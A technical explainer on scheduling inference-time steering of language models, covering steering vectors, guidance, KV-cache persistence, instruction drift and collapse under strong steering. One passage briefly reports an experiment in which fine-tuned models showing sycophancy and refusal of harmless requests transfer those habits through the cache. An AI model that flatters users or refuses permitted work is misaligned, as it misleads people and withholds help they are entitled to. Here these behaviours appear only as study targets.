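# Scheduling the strength of inference-time steering over long outputs and agent runs

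## What is being scheduled

Inference-time steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model generates text, without retraining it. Developers use it to make a model refuse harmful requests, keep a polite tone or write its answers in a fixed format. Activation steering does this by changing the model's internal activations, usually by adding a vector to them. Other methods amplify the effect of an instruction on each prediction, or insert a message into the text the model is working from. For any of these methods, a schedule is the rule that sets when the steering acts and how strongly. It may apply steering at every token, only at the start, with fading strength, or only when something goes wrong.

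The schedule hardly matters for a one-sentence answer. It matters more when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, or works through a long task as an agent, calling tools and reading the results. Over that length, constant steering can do damage at many points, while the effect of brief steering may wear off before the end.

### One token at a time

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The program running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 passes. The first pass starts from the last token of the prompt and produces the first token of the answer.

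Within a forward pass, each token has a vector of some thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it back in. The vector after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, a direction added at a middle layer remains for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it.

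Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The layer turns each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. This calculation uses only the newest query, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out, but it needs the keys and values of every earlier token. These do not change once the model has computed them, so the program stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, each token adds about 330 kilobytes to it.

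The cache is one reason a push can have effects after it has ended. If someone alters a token's vector at layer 15, the layers above compute that token's keys and values from the altered vector and store them in the cache. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe the change as spreading vertically, through the remaining layers, and horizontally, into future tokens. Their own method edits the cache instead of the residual stream. It does this once, after the model has processed the prompt, and makes no further changes during generation.

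### The steering vector

The usual way to find a direction is difference of means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate it with code safety. One runs the model on a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones, records the activations at one chosen layer, and averages them within each set. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

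v = mean(activations on safe prompts) − mean(activations on malicious prompts)

Subtracting the averages roughly cancels whatever the two sets share, such as being about code, and leaves a vector that points from malicious to safe. If activations had only two components, a safe average of (3, 1) and a malicious average of (1, 1) would give v = (2, 0). A single pair of prompts can be enough to build a vector, as in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise.

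Steering then adds a multiple of v to the residual stream at the chosen layer:

h_t′ = h_t + α_t v

Here h_t is the activation at token t and α_t is the strength. With α_t = 0.5, an activation of (0.5, 4) becomes (1.5, 4). Its component along v, called the projection, rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the rest is unchanged. A negative strength steers away from the behaviour. The layer and vector normally stay fixed during generation, so the schedule is the sequence α_0, α_1, α_2 and so on. Even the earliest methods used different sequences. *Steering Llama 2* added its vector at every position after the prompt, while the earlier single-pair method added its vector only at the first position.

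Values of α are hard to compare between papers because they depend on the length of v. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) scales v to length one and expresses strength as a multiple of the typical length of an activation, testing multiples of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) reports steering weights of 400 and 600 for mathematical reasoning. We can't tell which steering is stronger without knowing the lengths of the vectors and activations involved.

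### Guidance and inserted messages

Classifier-free guidance leaves the activations alone and works on predictions. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed it for diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in steps. The model predicts twice, once with a condition such as a text prompt and once without it, and the method exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = unconditional + γ × (conditional − unconditional)

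A weight γ of 0 ignores the condition, 1 gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and anything above 1 pushes the prediction further in the direction the condition moves it. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) brought the formula to language models, where the predictions are log-probabilities of the next token. If an instruction to sound enthusiastic raises a word's probability from 2 to 10 percent, a factor of 5, then the factor is about 11 at γ = 1.5 and 125 at γ = 3, before the program rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. A language model needs no special training for this, since it can make the unconditional prediction from the same text with the instruction deleted. Making this second prediction for every token almost doubles the computation.

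Sanchez and colleagues also use a "negative prompt" as the starting point in place of the unconditional prediction. A negative prompt is an instruction that the output should move away from.

Activation steering is off at α = 0, but guidance is off at γ = 1, so the amount of guidance at time t is γ_t − 1. Ho and Salimans write the same guidance formula as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional, so their w equals γ − 1. Setting γ to 1 therefore adds no guidance, while setting w to 1 doubles the difference between the conditional and unconditional terms.

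Inserting a message is a cruder way to steer, but it works on models whose activations only the developer can access. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies four kinds of message for agents: a reflection on progress written by the agent's own model, a critic's feedback with a corrected action, a next action written by a stronger model, and advice based on a list of common failures. In each case the system adds one message to the agent's context and leaves the agent otherwise unchanged. A message has wording instead of a coefficient, so scheduling it means deciding whether and when to send it. The message also stays in the context after it is inserted. The reflection message tells the agent to reflect in the same way before every later action, so a single insertion sets up a recurring intervention.

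### Five shapes and their doses

In a 1,000-token answer, for example, t runs from 0 (the last prompt token) to 999. The peak strength is 1 for every schedule here. Full steering holds α_t at 1 throughout the answer. Prefix steering holds it at 1 for the first k positions and then stops. Zhu and Zhu compare these with two gradual schedules. Linear decay uses α_t = 1 − t/K until the strength reaches zero at t = K. Exponential decay uses α_t = exp(−t/τ), with τ set to 128.

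The remaining shape depends on the text. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, write the intervention as h_t + m_t α v, where m_t is either 0 or 1. In the simpler of their two methods, m_t is 1 whenever the projection onto the wanted direction is at or below a threshold, so the method steers only tokens that are off target. This is a form of adaptive steering, in which the strength depends on the model's current state.

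The total dose is the sum of α_t over the answer.

| Schedule | Strength at t = 100 | Strength at t = 500 | Total dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Linear decay, K = 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 500.5 |
| Threshold-triggered, firing on 20% of tokens | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 200 |
| Exponential decay, τ = 128 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 128.4 |
| Prefix, five tokens | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Prefix, one token | 0 | 0 | 1 |

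All six rows have the same peak strength, but their doses differ by a factor of up to a thousand. An experiment that matches two schedules on peak strength therefore compares very different amounts of steering. If constant steering does more harm than a prefix, the cause may be the timing or the larger total amount.

The label "decay" does not determine the dose either. Xie's schedule is α_t = α × (1/(1 + ωt))^k, where ω and k set how fast the strength falls. Xie remarks that the coefficient drops to 1 after eight or nine steps, which roughly fits ω = 1 and k = 3. With those values and a peak strength of 1, the dose is about 1.2, so the schedule is nearly the same as steering only the first token.

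The table's 20 percent for the threshold rule is an assumption, because the dose depends on how often the text goes off target. Eshraghi and colleagues therefore set a budget, the expected share of tokens that a method may steer, and calibrate the threshold to meet it. When α is fixed, methods with equal budgets have equal expected doses, and any remaining difference between them comes from which tokens they steer.

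Dose is still only a total, and it doesn't account for where the pushes occur. A push at the first position stays in the cache for the 999 passes that follow, while a push at the last position affects no later pass. Zhu and Zhu give a more careful conversion for a single attention head. A push at one position can replace weaker pushes at many positions if its strength equals theirs multiplied by the head's total attention on all the steered positions and divided by its attention on the one position. If the head attends equally to 100 positions steered at strength 0.1, the replacement has strength 10 and the two doses are equal, but they differ when attention is uneven. The derivation also holds the rest of the model's state fixed. That state changes during real generation, so the derivation doesn't show that the two interventions would produce the same text.

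### Three clocks

The letter t can also cause confusion, because it counts token positions in the formulas above but denoising steps in a diffusion model. A language model adds each token to the end of the text and does not go back to revise it. Ho and Salimans's sampling procedure starts with a full image of pure noise and replaces the whole image with a cleaner version at each step. Early in sampling, the diffusion model therefore has a rough version of the whole image, while a language model early in its answer has only a few finished words.

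In an agent run, a schedule can count either tokens or agent steps. Li, Duan and colleagues define an agent step as one round of reasoning, action and observation, and the trajectory as the record of all the steps. One step can contain thousands of tokens. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens in each of 20 steps and is steered with exponential decay at a constant of 128. If the constant counts tokens, the strength falls to 0.04 percent of its starting value by the end of the first step, and the other 19 steps are practically unsteered. If it counts agent steps, the strength is still 86 percent of its starting value in the last one. "Steer the first five tokens" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean five tokens in the whole run or five at the start of every step. Tool results also enter the context, but the model doesn't generate them, so a rule that steers every generated token skips them.

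### Control and capability

Researchers judge a schedule by control, which is how often the wanted behaviour appears, and capability, which is how well the model still does unrelated tasks. Neither score is worth much alone. For example, a model that answers every message with "Sorry" has perfect control on harmful requests but no capability. For safety, Zhu and Zhu measure control as the share of harmful requests that get a safe response and capability as accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They tune the strength by choosing the setting with the most control among those that keep at least 80 percent of the unsteered model's capability. One schedule clearly beats another only if it does better on one score without doing worse on the other. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much capability a developer is willing to give up for control.

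Increasing the steering strength does not reliably increase control. In a simplified model of a transformer, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the strength α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths, so there is a middle range where the concept is favoured and the output has not yet collapsed onto a few tokens. The peak also moves with the context, which is a reason to vary the strength.

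Agent evaluations often use the final task score for both measures, and the harm is easy to overlook. An inserted message can rescue a failing run, but if a run would have earned full marks anyway, the message can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

### What has to continue

A schedule that stops early can work only if something other than steering keeps the behaviour going. The cause might be the altered keys and values in the cache, or some lasting internal state that they support. It might also be the text that the model wrote while it was being steered, which is now part of its context. Zhu and Zhu raise both possibilities and say that their experiments cannot distinguish between them.

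The cache alone may not be enough. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) shows that when two different prompts precede the same continuation, the difference they make to the model's hidden states shrinks as the continuation gets longer. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that older chatbots departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. If a behaviour persists mainly through the text already written, a refusal should be easy to sustain, because each sentence of it makes further refusal more likely. A rule about the format of a final answer should be harder to sustain, since pages of reasoning may contain no trace of it. The choice of schedule therefore depends on what must persist for a behaviour to continue.

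## How an early influence lasts or fades

An early intervention can affect a late token through altered states in the KV cache or through the text the model wrote while steered. If steering makes a model open its answer in German, the German words stay in the context, and even an unsteered model would probably continue in German from there. Xiang calls the hidden states the interior and the text the exterior, because any observer can read the text but only the network can use its hidden states.

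Ordinary generation mixes the two routes, because a model in a different state also writes different text. An experimenter has to hold one route fixed to measure the other.

### The same text after two prompts

Xiang placed the same human-written Wikipedia passage after two different prompts and recorded the residual stream at each token of the passage. Because the passage is identical in both runs, any difference between the hidden states must come from the prompt. Some prompt pairs differed in a single word, others were paraphrases or French translations, and the most extreme pairs were two unrelated sentences. The models were small, with between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

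The difference shrinks roughly as a power of t, the number of tokens since the prompt:

difference(t) ∝ t^(−α)

In trained models α is about 0.55–0.7 beyond the first few layers. In untrained models with the same architecture it is about 0.2–0.5, so training makes the prompt's trace fade faster. If α is 0.6, about 8 percent of the difference at token 16 remains at token 1,024, where the distance is 64 times as large (64^(−0.6) ≈ 0.08). About 10 percent would remain if α were 0.55, and about 5 percent if it were 0.7.

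| Decay | Left at token 16 | Token 64 | Token 256 | Token 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 0.35 (typical untrained) | 100% | 62% | 38% | 23% |
| Power law, α = 0.6 (typical trained) | 100% | 44% | 19% | 8% |
| Power law, α = 1 | 100% | 25% | 6% | 1.6% |
| Exponential, τ = 128 | 100% | 69% | 15% | 0.04% |

The last row uses the time constant of the exponential steering schedule described earlier. A power law falls quickly at first and then slowly. With α = 0.6, each doubling of the distance removes about a third of the remaining influence, whether from 16 to 32 tokens or from 512 to 1,024.

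A bigger difference between the prompts produces a bigger trace, but the trace doesn't fade more slowly relative to its size. In the last measured layer of the trained 160-million-parameter model, α was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a one-word change. Paraphrases faded somewhat more slowly, with an α of 0.59.

I would not extend these curves far beyond the measured range, which ended at about 2,000 tokens.

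The decay in the trained Qwen2.5 models slowed near the end of that range, and α in the smaller model fell to between 0.23 and 0.57 over the last doubling. Xiang ruled out sampling bias and document structure as causes, and traced part of the slowdown to attention that oscillates with distance. The text also affected the rate of decay, since the deep layers of trained models lost the prompt more slowly when Xiang shuffled the sentences of the passages.

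*Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) fits a different curve in a related experiment. It rescores the same poems under different prompts and compares the token probabilities. It models the gap between them as y = a·e^(−bx) + c, an exponential decay towards a floor c, fitted over positions 10 to 100. Taken literally, the floor means that some of the prompt's influence never goes away. But the slow tail of a power law can look like a floor over such a short range, so the two results may not conflict.

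### Dilution, direct paths and relays

The simplest reason a prompt's influence fades is dilution. A token i positions after a prompt of P tokens can attend to P + i positions. If it spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would be P/(P + i). For a 30-token prompt, that share is half at i = 30 and 3 percent at i = 970. Real attention is uneven, but if attention scores stay within fixed limits, the prompt's share must eventually shrink as the context grows.

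Xiang turns this into a theorem. For a transformer with L layers and a fixed continuation,

difference(t) = O(P (log t)^(L−1) / t)

The proof assumes softmax attention, bounded attention scores and, as in most current models, normalisation of the input to each block. It also assumes that the activations entering those normalisation steps never come close to zero, which Xiang checked on the measured sequences but did not prove in general. The theorem doesn't cover sliding-window attention, where the number of visible tokens stops growing.

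The bound shows what happens in the very long run, but it is too loose to be useful at any length that anyone has measured. Its constant grows exponentially with the gap between a token's highest and lowest attention scores. In the first three layers of the trained 160-million-parameter model, the median gap is 17 to 18, and e^17 is about 24 million. For a 30-token prompt, the bound therefore becomes informative only after hundreds of millions of tokens. The logarithmic factor, which exceeds a billion with 12 layers and t = 1,024, loosens the bound further. The figure of 0.55–0.7 is thus a measurement on small models, consistent with the theorem but not predicted by it.

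The logarithms come from relays. A late token can attend to the prompt directly, or it can attend to a relay, which is a continuation token that already carries information from the prompt. The first layer has no relays because the continuation tokens have not yet attended to anything, and each further layer allows one more hop. An early influence can therefore travel through tokens whose wording shows no sign of it.

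In the untrained 160-million-parameter model, relays made up 73 to 97 percent of the late squared difference beyond the first layer, and they barely faded. They began to weaken early in training, after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens. In the finished model, relays still accounted for about half. By then, however, the direct and relay contributions partly cancelled, so their separate decay rates no longer predicted the total.

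To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added a bonus to the attention scores on the prompt. The bonus grew with the logarithm of the distance, which cancelled the dilution. In the last layer measured, α dropped from 0.65 to 0.25. The same bonus on an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation lowered α only to 0.53. Cancelling the dilution also raised perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, by 16 percent.

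### When a faint trace still matters

A small difference in the hidden states changes nothing at most positions, but at a few it can change which token comes next. A remaining difference of 8 percent therefore does not mean that 8 percent of the effect on behaviour remains.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, give the clearest evidence of how an early influence lasts or fades. They studied three reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which tend to reason at length after opening with "Okay" or "Alright" and more briefly after "To" or "First". They took the first 200 tokens of an existing piece of reasoning, replaced only the opening token, and let the model continue.

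On grade-school maths problems, replacing a long opening with "To" cut the smallest model's remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average. Replacing a short opening with "Okay" raised it from 48 tokens to 510, but the same change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's only from 43 to 75. Accuracy fell by about three points at most, so the swap did not simply break the models' reasoning.

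Liu and colleagues then compared the next-token predictions under "First" and "Okay" at every position. The tenth of positions where the predictions differed most accounted for 69 to 82 percent of the total difference. Blocking attention from these positions to the opening token narrowed the gap in reasoning length by 51 to 96 percent. Blocking it at every third position narrowed the gap less, although it affected more positions.

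This is evidence against the idea that the text carries the entire effect. One cached token still influenced the outcome after 199 identical tokens, largely by the direct path. The result is compatible with Xiang's decay law if a small difference in the cache occasionally changes a token, such as one that starts another round of checking. The text then differs too and can carry the effect further.

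Changing a model's internal states for the prompt can also start a behaviour, even if the wording stays the same. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models to show twelve behaviours. They then copied the cached keys and values of the prompt from each fine-tuned model into the original model, which wrote the answer. Habits such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly transferred. Dispositions such as sycophancy transferred substantially, in some cases only when they also copied the cache for the answer tokens. Skills such as extracting records into a structured format mostly did not transfer.

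Much of the effect came from a few positions, including the last token of the prompt, which is also where prefix steering starts. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning may act like learned steering written into the prompt, activating behaviour that the original model can already express. If so, brief steering should be better at bringing out an existing habit than at adding a skill the model lacks. The experiment doesn't show that the cache alone sustains the habit, because once the original model has written a few German words, those words are also in its context.

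In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated the cache's effect on internal states from the effect of the words. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under two persona prompts, forced both runs through the same tokens, and overwrote one run's cache with the other's. The hidden state at layer 28 shifted towards the other run's persona, so the cache held information that the words did not. The test covered only one pair of personas and ten replies of at most 50 tokens, and it could not show a change in behaviour because the words were fixed.

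### Instruction drift and its remedies

Users first noticed this fading as instruction drift, in which a chatbot gradually stops following an instruction given at the start of the conversation. Li and colleagues measured it in 2024 by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. After each round, the researchers asked a test question whose answer a short program could score, for example by checking whether it was in French. Across 200 conversations, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds and began to follow the other chatbot's prompt.

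Li and colleagues linked the drift to attention decay. In one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level within a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If attention were simply diluted evenly, the share would fall smoothly with every token. They propose that a model's own words stay close to the prompt in the model's internal space, while the other speaker's words bring in new directions. They support this with an idealised model rather than a direct test. If they are right, outside text, such as a tool result in an agent run, would weaken an early influence more than the same number of tokens from the model itself.

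They compared three remedies:

- Prompt repetition inserts the system prompt again before some of the user's messages.
- Classifier-free guidance uses the system prompt as its condition.
- Split-softmax, their own method, raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent.

All three methods reduce general ability to some extent, so the researchers compared them at settings that lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test by the same amount. Split-softmax generally gave the best trade-off. It worked better early in the conversation, while repetition worked better later but used up much of the context window. Guidance was very effective in the first round and much less effective afterwards.

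Xiang's decay law may explain that last result. With a constant γ, guidance adds less as the prompt's effect on the predictions shrinks. If that effect fell to 8 percent of its initial value, the amount of guidance, γ − 1, would have to rise about twelvefold for guidance to have the same effect as before. This seems to favor a schedule that increases the strength as the output gets longer.

Xiang's own test suggests that extra attention to an instruction helps, but it gives little support for increasing that attention over time. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chatbot with a system prompt telling it to answer only in French, while a user asked in English for one chapter of a story after another. Without any attention bonus, 78 percent of the eight-turn conversations stayed in French throughout. Giving the instruction an attention bonus that grew with log t raised this to 84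 percent at a low strength and 91 percent at a higher one. Constant bonuses with the same averages gave 84 and 88 percent. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so the gap between 91 and 88 percent is a single conversation.

When Xiang forced the same chatbot to write one long answer, the extra attention had the side effect of raising the share of outputs in which the chatbot talked about the instruction in the second half, from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent.

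Work since 2024 has mostly confirmed the drift and tried ways to renew the instruction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites several studies in which compliance falls as conversations get longer, including one across multiple model architectures. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model broke its word limit in the second and third turns as conflicting style requests built up, and a reminder in the fourth turn restored compliance. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that stores standing instructions separately from the rest of the conversation. Removing that store lowered the system's score for following instructions from 8.18 to 1.95.

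*DIAL* (2026) compares stating a concept once, in the first user message, with steering toward it at every token. Steering kept more of the concept in later turns. When the prompt restated the concept in every turn, combining the prompt with steering kept the most. These results are consistent with an influence that fades unless it is renewed, but they don't show how much of the loss happens in the cache.

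### Lasting through layers and lasting through tokens

"Persistence" can mean that an added vector lasts through the remaining layers for one token, or that its effects last through later tokens.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether a steering vector's effect persists through later layers once the vector is removed. They used function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the average outputs of attention heads that help with a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one. The subtraction removes the vector itself but leaves whatever the layers in between have computed from it. If those layers had already used the vector to form a separate representation of the task, the effect should survive.

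The vector's effect did not last when the vector was removed early in any of the fourteen cases, which covered two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Much of the effect remained only when the vector was subtracted at block 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama, so it depended on the vector still being present through most of the network. Comparison vectors also began to affect the answers at similar depths, so even the effect that remained after late removal is weak evidence for a self-sustaining task state.

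The test scored short answers directly after the steered position, so it provides little evidence about later tokens. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 also wouldn't remove the altered keys and values that the model had already stored between the two layers, so later tokens could still attend to them.

Sun and colleagues studied how continued steering affects a Llama model from one token to the next, pushing it towards a persona at layer 24 or 28 of 32. With their main controller, the model's own processing moved the state back almost exactly as far at every step, in nearly the opposite direction, so the pushes did not build up. Belitsky and colleagues argue, by contrast, that repeated activation steering can compound across layers and tokens. The depth of the intervention may explain the disagreement, because a push near the top of the network can alter the keys and values of only the few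 layers above it. Sun and colleagues did not test earlier layers.

An edit can last much longer when later computation depends on the edited value. Shih and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write the current state after each one. They then changed the internal value of a written state without changing the visible token. In 80 to 91 percent of test cases, depending on the version of the task, the main model applied the next move to the altered value. In one version, each of the next three states was still consistent with the edit on about 86 percent of items. By then, though, the model had written a new state based on the edit, so the text could carry the change forward.

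### What to expect when steering stops early

If steered activations behave like prompts, the direct effect of brief steering should fade over the following tokens, and any lasting effect should come largely through the generated text. This is an inference, since Xiang changed prompts rather than activations.

Some theory supports carrying the result over. Zhu and Zhu prove that, for a single attention head and under mild conditions, changing one existing token's activation can have exactly the same effect on the head's output as adding a prompt token. But their proof constructs a special change for each case and holds the surrounding states fixed, and an ordinary steering vector need not meet those conditions. It can also be far larger than any change a prompt would cause. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues used were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical natural change in activation.

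Stronger early steering might therefore leave a larger trace without changing how quickly it fades. With α = 0.6, doubling the size of the initial trace would keep it above a given level for about 3.2 times as many tokens. That could matter over a few hundred tokens, but it is a poor way to influence the end of a long output, because high strengths can damage the text at the start.

Xiang's free-generation test supports the idea that text can sustain a behaviour that shows in every sentence. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text with 81 to 84 percent accuracy, but it could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. The test used only three scenes, and some outputs switched language partway through. Inside the model, the trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as the trace of a single changed word,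 so the text probably kept the language going.

Zhu and Zhu report that prefix steering still works for final-answer formats after reasoning, even though these formats should be harder to sustain through the text. This suggests the direct path may sometimes matter more than the average decay implies.

An experiment could separate the two routes by varying the text and the cache independently. The model would first write two openings of a few hundred tokens, one with brief steering at the start and one without. It would then process each opening twice, once with the same brief steering and once without, and continue unsteered from each of the four combinations.

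| Opening text | Cache | What a lasting effect would show |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | Steered | The ordinary effect of brief steering |
| Steered | Unsteered | The text is enough |
| Unsteered | Steered | The cache is enough |
| Unsteered | Unsteered | How often the behaviour occurs anyway |

The first prediction after the forced opening would be the cleanest measurement, because the two routes mix again as soon as the model writes freely. Blocking attention to the steered position, as Liu and colleagues did with the opening token, would then separate the direct path from relays. For a behaviour such as language, steered text with an unsteered cache should do almost as well as ordinary brief steering, based on Xiang's results. For a final-answer format, unsteered text with a steered cache would be the most informative combination, because any effect there could not have come from the words.

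## Constant strength over long outputs and conversations

The obvious remedy for an early push that fades is full steering, which keeps pushing at every generated token. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice. The developer has only the strength to tune and needs no detector to decide when to steer. Full steering should also suit behaviours that leave little trace in the text, since it doesn't rely on the text to sustain them.

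Constant-strength steering keeps adding the same vector even though the state it acts on changes. By token 500, the cache and the text already carry the effects of earlier steering, and the method still adds the full vector. Belitsky and colleagues say this build-up makes activation steering sensitive to its settings. Developers often choose the strength by testing single short answers, in which the effects have had little time to build up.

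Steering at constant strength also acts where nothing needs correcting. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) say in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* that most methods steer all inputs alike and so make the model worse on those that need no steering.

### How strength changes the next word

The theory by Taimeskhanov and colleagues shows what a given strength does to a single prediction. Their simplified model sorts the vocabulary into separate concepts and learns the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Each token z then has a score for the concept being steered:

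M(z) = average log-probability of z after texts with the concept − average log-probability of z after texts without it

In this model, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each token by e^(αM) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose there are only three possible next words, and the model is steered towards joy:

| Strength α | "joyful" (M = 2) | "nice" (M = 1) | "table" (M = 0) |
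|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 4 | 84% | 14% | 3% |
| 6 | 98% | 2% | under 1% |

As steering gets stronger, a word gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the model's current predictions. That average also rises, so the probability of "nice" peaks at a strength of about 2.25 and then falls as "joyful" gains. Only the words with the highest M keep gaining, so strong steering concentrates probability on one or two words, which can easily lead to repetition.

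The probability of the concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve, so past a certain point more strength buys almost no extra control. Meanwhile the cost keeps growing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure it by cross-entropy, the model's average surprise at real text, and prove that for small α it rises by

½ × (average variance of M) × α²

Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. In tests of these predictions, the damage followed a U-shaped curve around zero strength in all eleven language models. The predicted S-curve also mostly held. Where it failed, the most probable next token was sometimes a punctuation mark, and the output degenerated.

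The effect of steering also has a ceiling in real transformers, because they normalise the residual stream before predicting a token. At a very high strength, the steering vector is much larger than everything else in the stream, so normalisation leaves little more than the vector's direction and the prediction no longer depends on the prompt. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens under steering towards joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the highest strength that causes no clear degeneration, then looking below it for the setting that gives the most control with acceptable side effects.

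The ceiling can change during a long answer, so a constant strength that is moderate at the first token can become severe later. Suppose the text has already turned joyful, so that the unsteered probabilities of the three words are now 10, 40 and 50 percent. By the same formula, a strength of 2 now gives "joyful" 61 percent, compared with 26 percent earlier. A strength of 0.8 would now be enough to reach 26 percent.

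The quadratic growth of harm with steering strength is also an argument for constant steering. A dose of 100 can be spread over 1,000 tokens at strength 0.1 or concentrated on 100 tokens at strength 1. If tokens didn't affect one another, the concentrated version would do ten times as much harm. The case against constant steering therefore depends on effects that carry over from one token to the next, which the theory leaves out because it treats each context separately.

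### Two kinds of collapse

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a 2026 ICML study, looks at how steered answers break down. It applies contrastive activation addition (CAA), the difference-of-means method from *Steering Llama 2*, to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for seven behaviours relevant to alignment. It distinguishes repetition collapse, in which the text loops, from truncation collapse, in which it breaks off too soon.

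Under some conditions the collapse is abrupt, so a setting that looks safe may be close to one that causes it. The risk also differs between behaviours, and between steering towards a behaviour and steering away from it. A developer therefore can't assume that a strength that is safe for one vector will be safe for another, or for the same vector with the sign reversed. The theory allows for this asymmetry, since a negative strength concentrates probability on a different set of tokens. Steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and kept the steering effective, which is the main reason to use prefix steering.

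Other tasks show the same link between strength and repetition. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries and found that high strengths consistently made the text repetitive. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered models from English into Chinese. Strong steering in later layers made the output increasingly repetitive, in some cases while the share of answers in Chinese stayed high. Honesty steering with a fixed coefficient has also made conversations more repetitive than selective steering did.

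In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues measured the damage by steering Llama 3.1 8B while it answered ordinary instructions. Full steering raised perplexity from 23.0 to 48.6 and the share of repeated three-word sequences from 1 to 12 percent. AI judges preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one only 38 to 40 percent of the time. A rival method that steered a fifth of the tokens reduced perplexity to 27.2 and repetition to 3 percent, but the judges still preferred its answers only 40 to 42 percent of the time.

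*A Coin Flip Per Token* tests whether every token needs steering. Its steering directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, often with recognisable meanings. The method steers each token at random with probability p. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95 percent of the reduction in toxicity. For emotions, steering 70 percent of tokens gave over 75 percent of the full effect. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered, even though every method ran with three safeguards against degenerate text, including a repetition penalty.

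Half the dose gave 95 percent of the effect, perhaps because the full dose was near the flat top of an S-curve, or because steered tokens influence their unsteered neighbours. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because effects and fluency were compared at a fixed strength, so steering fewer tokens also lowered the dose. A separate search found that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls. Much of full steering is evidently redundant, but steering every token more weakly might save as much as skipping tokens at random.

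### How bad text feeds on itself

Repetition also reinforces itself. Once a phrase has appeared twice, a third appearance becomes more likely, so steering only has to start the repetition for it to continue. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) lists self-reinforcing next-token prediction among the standard explanations for repetition.

An art project gives an unusually long test of this loop. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write an endless sea story from its own previous passages, starting with the opening of a Joseph Conrad novella. They steered it between calm and storm, keeping the strength constant within each passage but changing it between passages as the storm rose and fell. In runs of 529 passages of up to 150 tokens each, an AI judge rated 50 percent of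 passages degenerate without steering, 65 percent with ordinary steering at every token, and 44 percent with a prompt naming the weather. Steering mainly increased incoherence and made the model slip into a chatbot's voice, for example by offering a crisis hotline.

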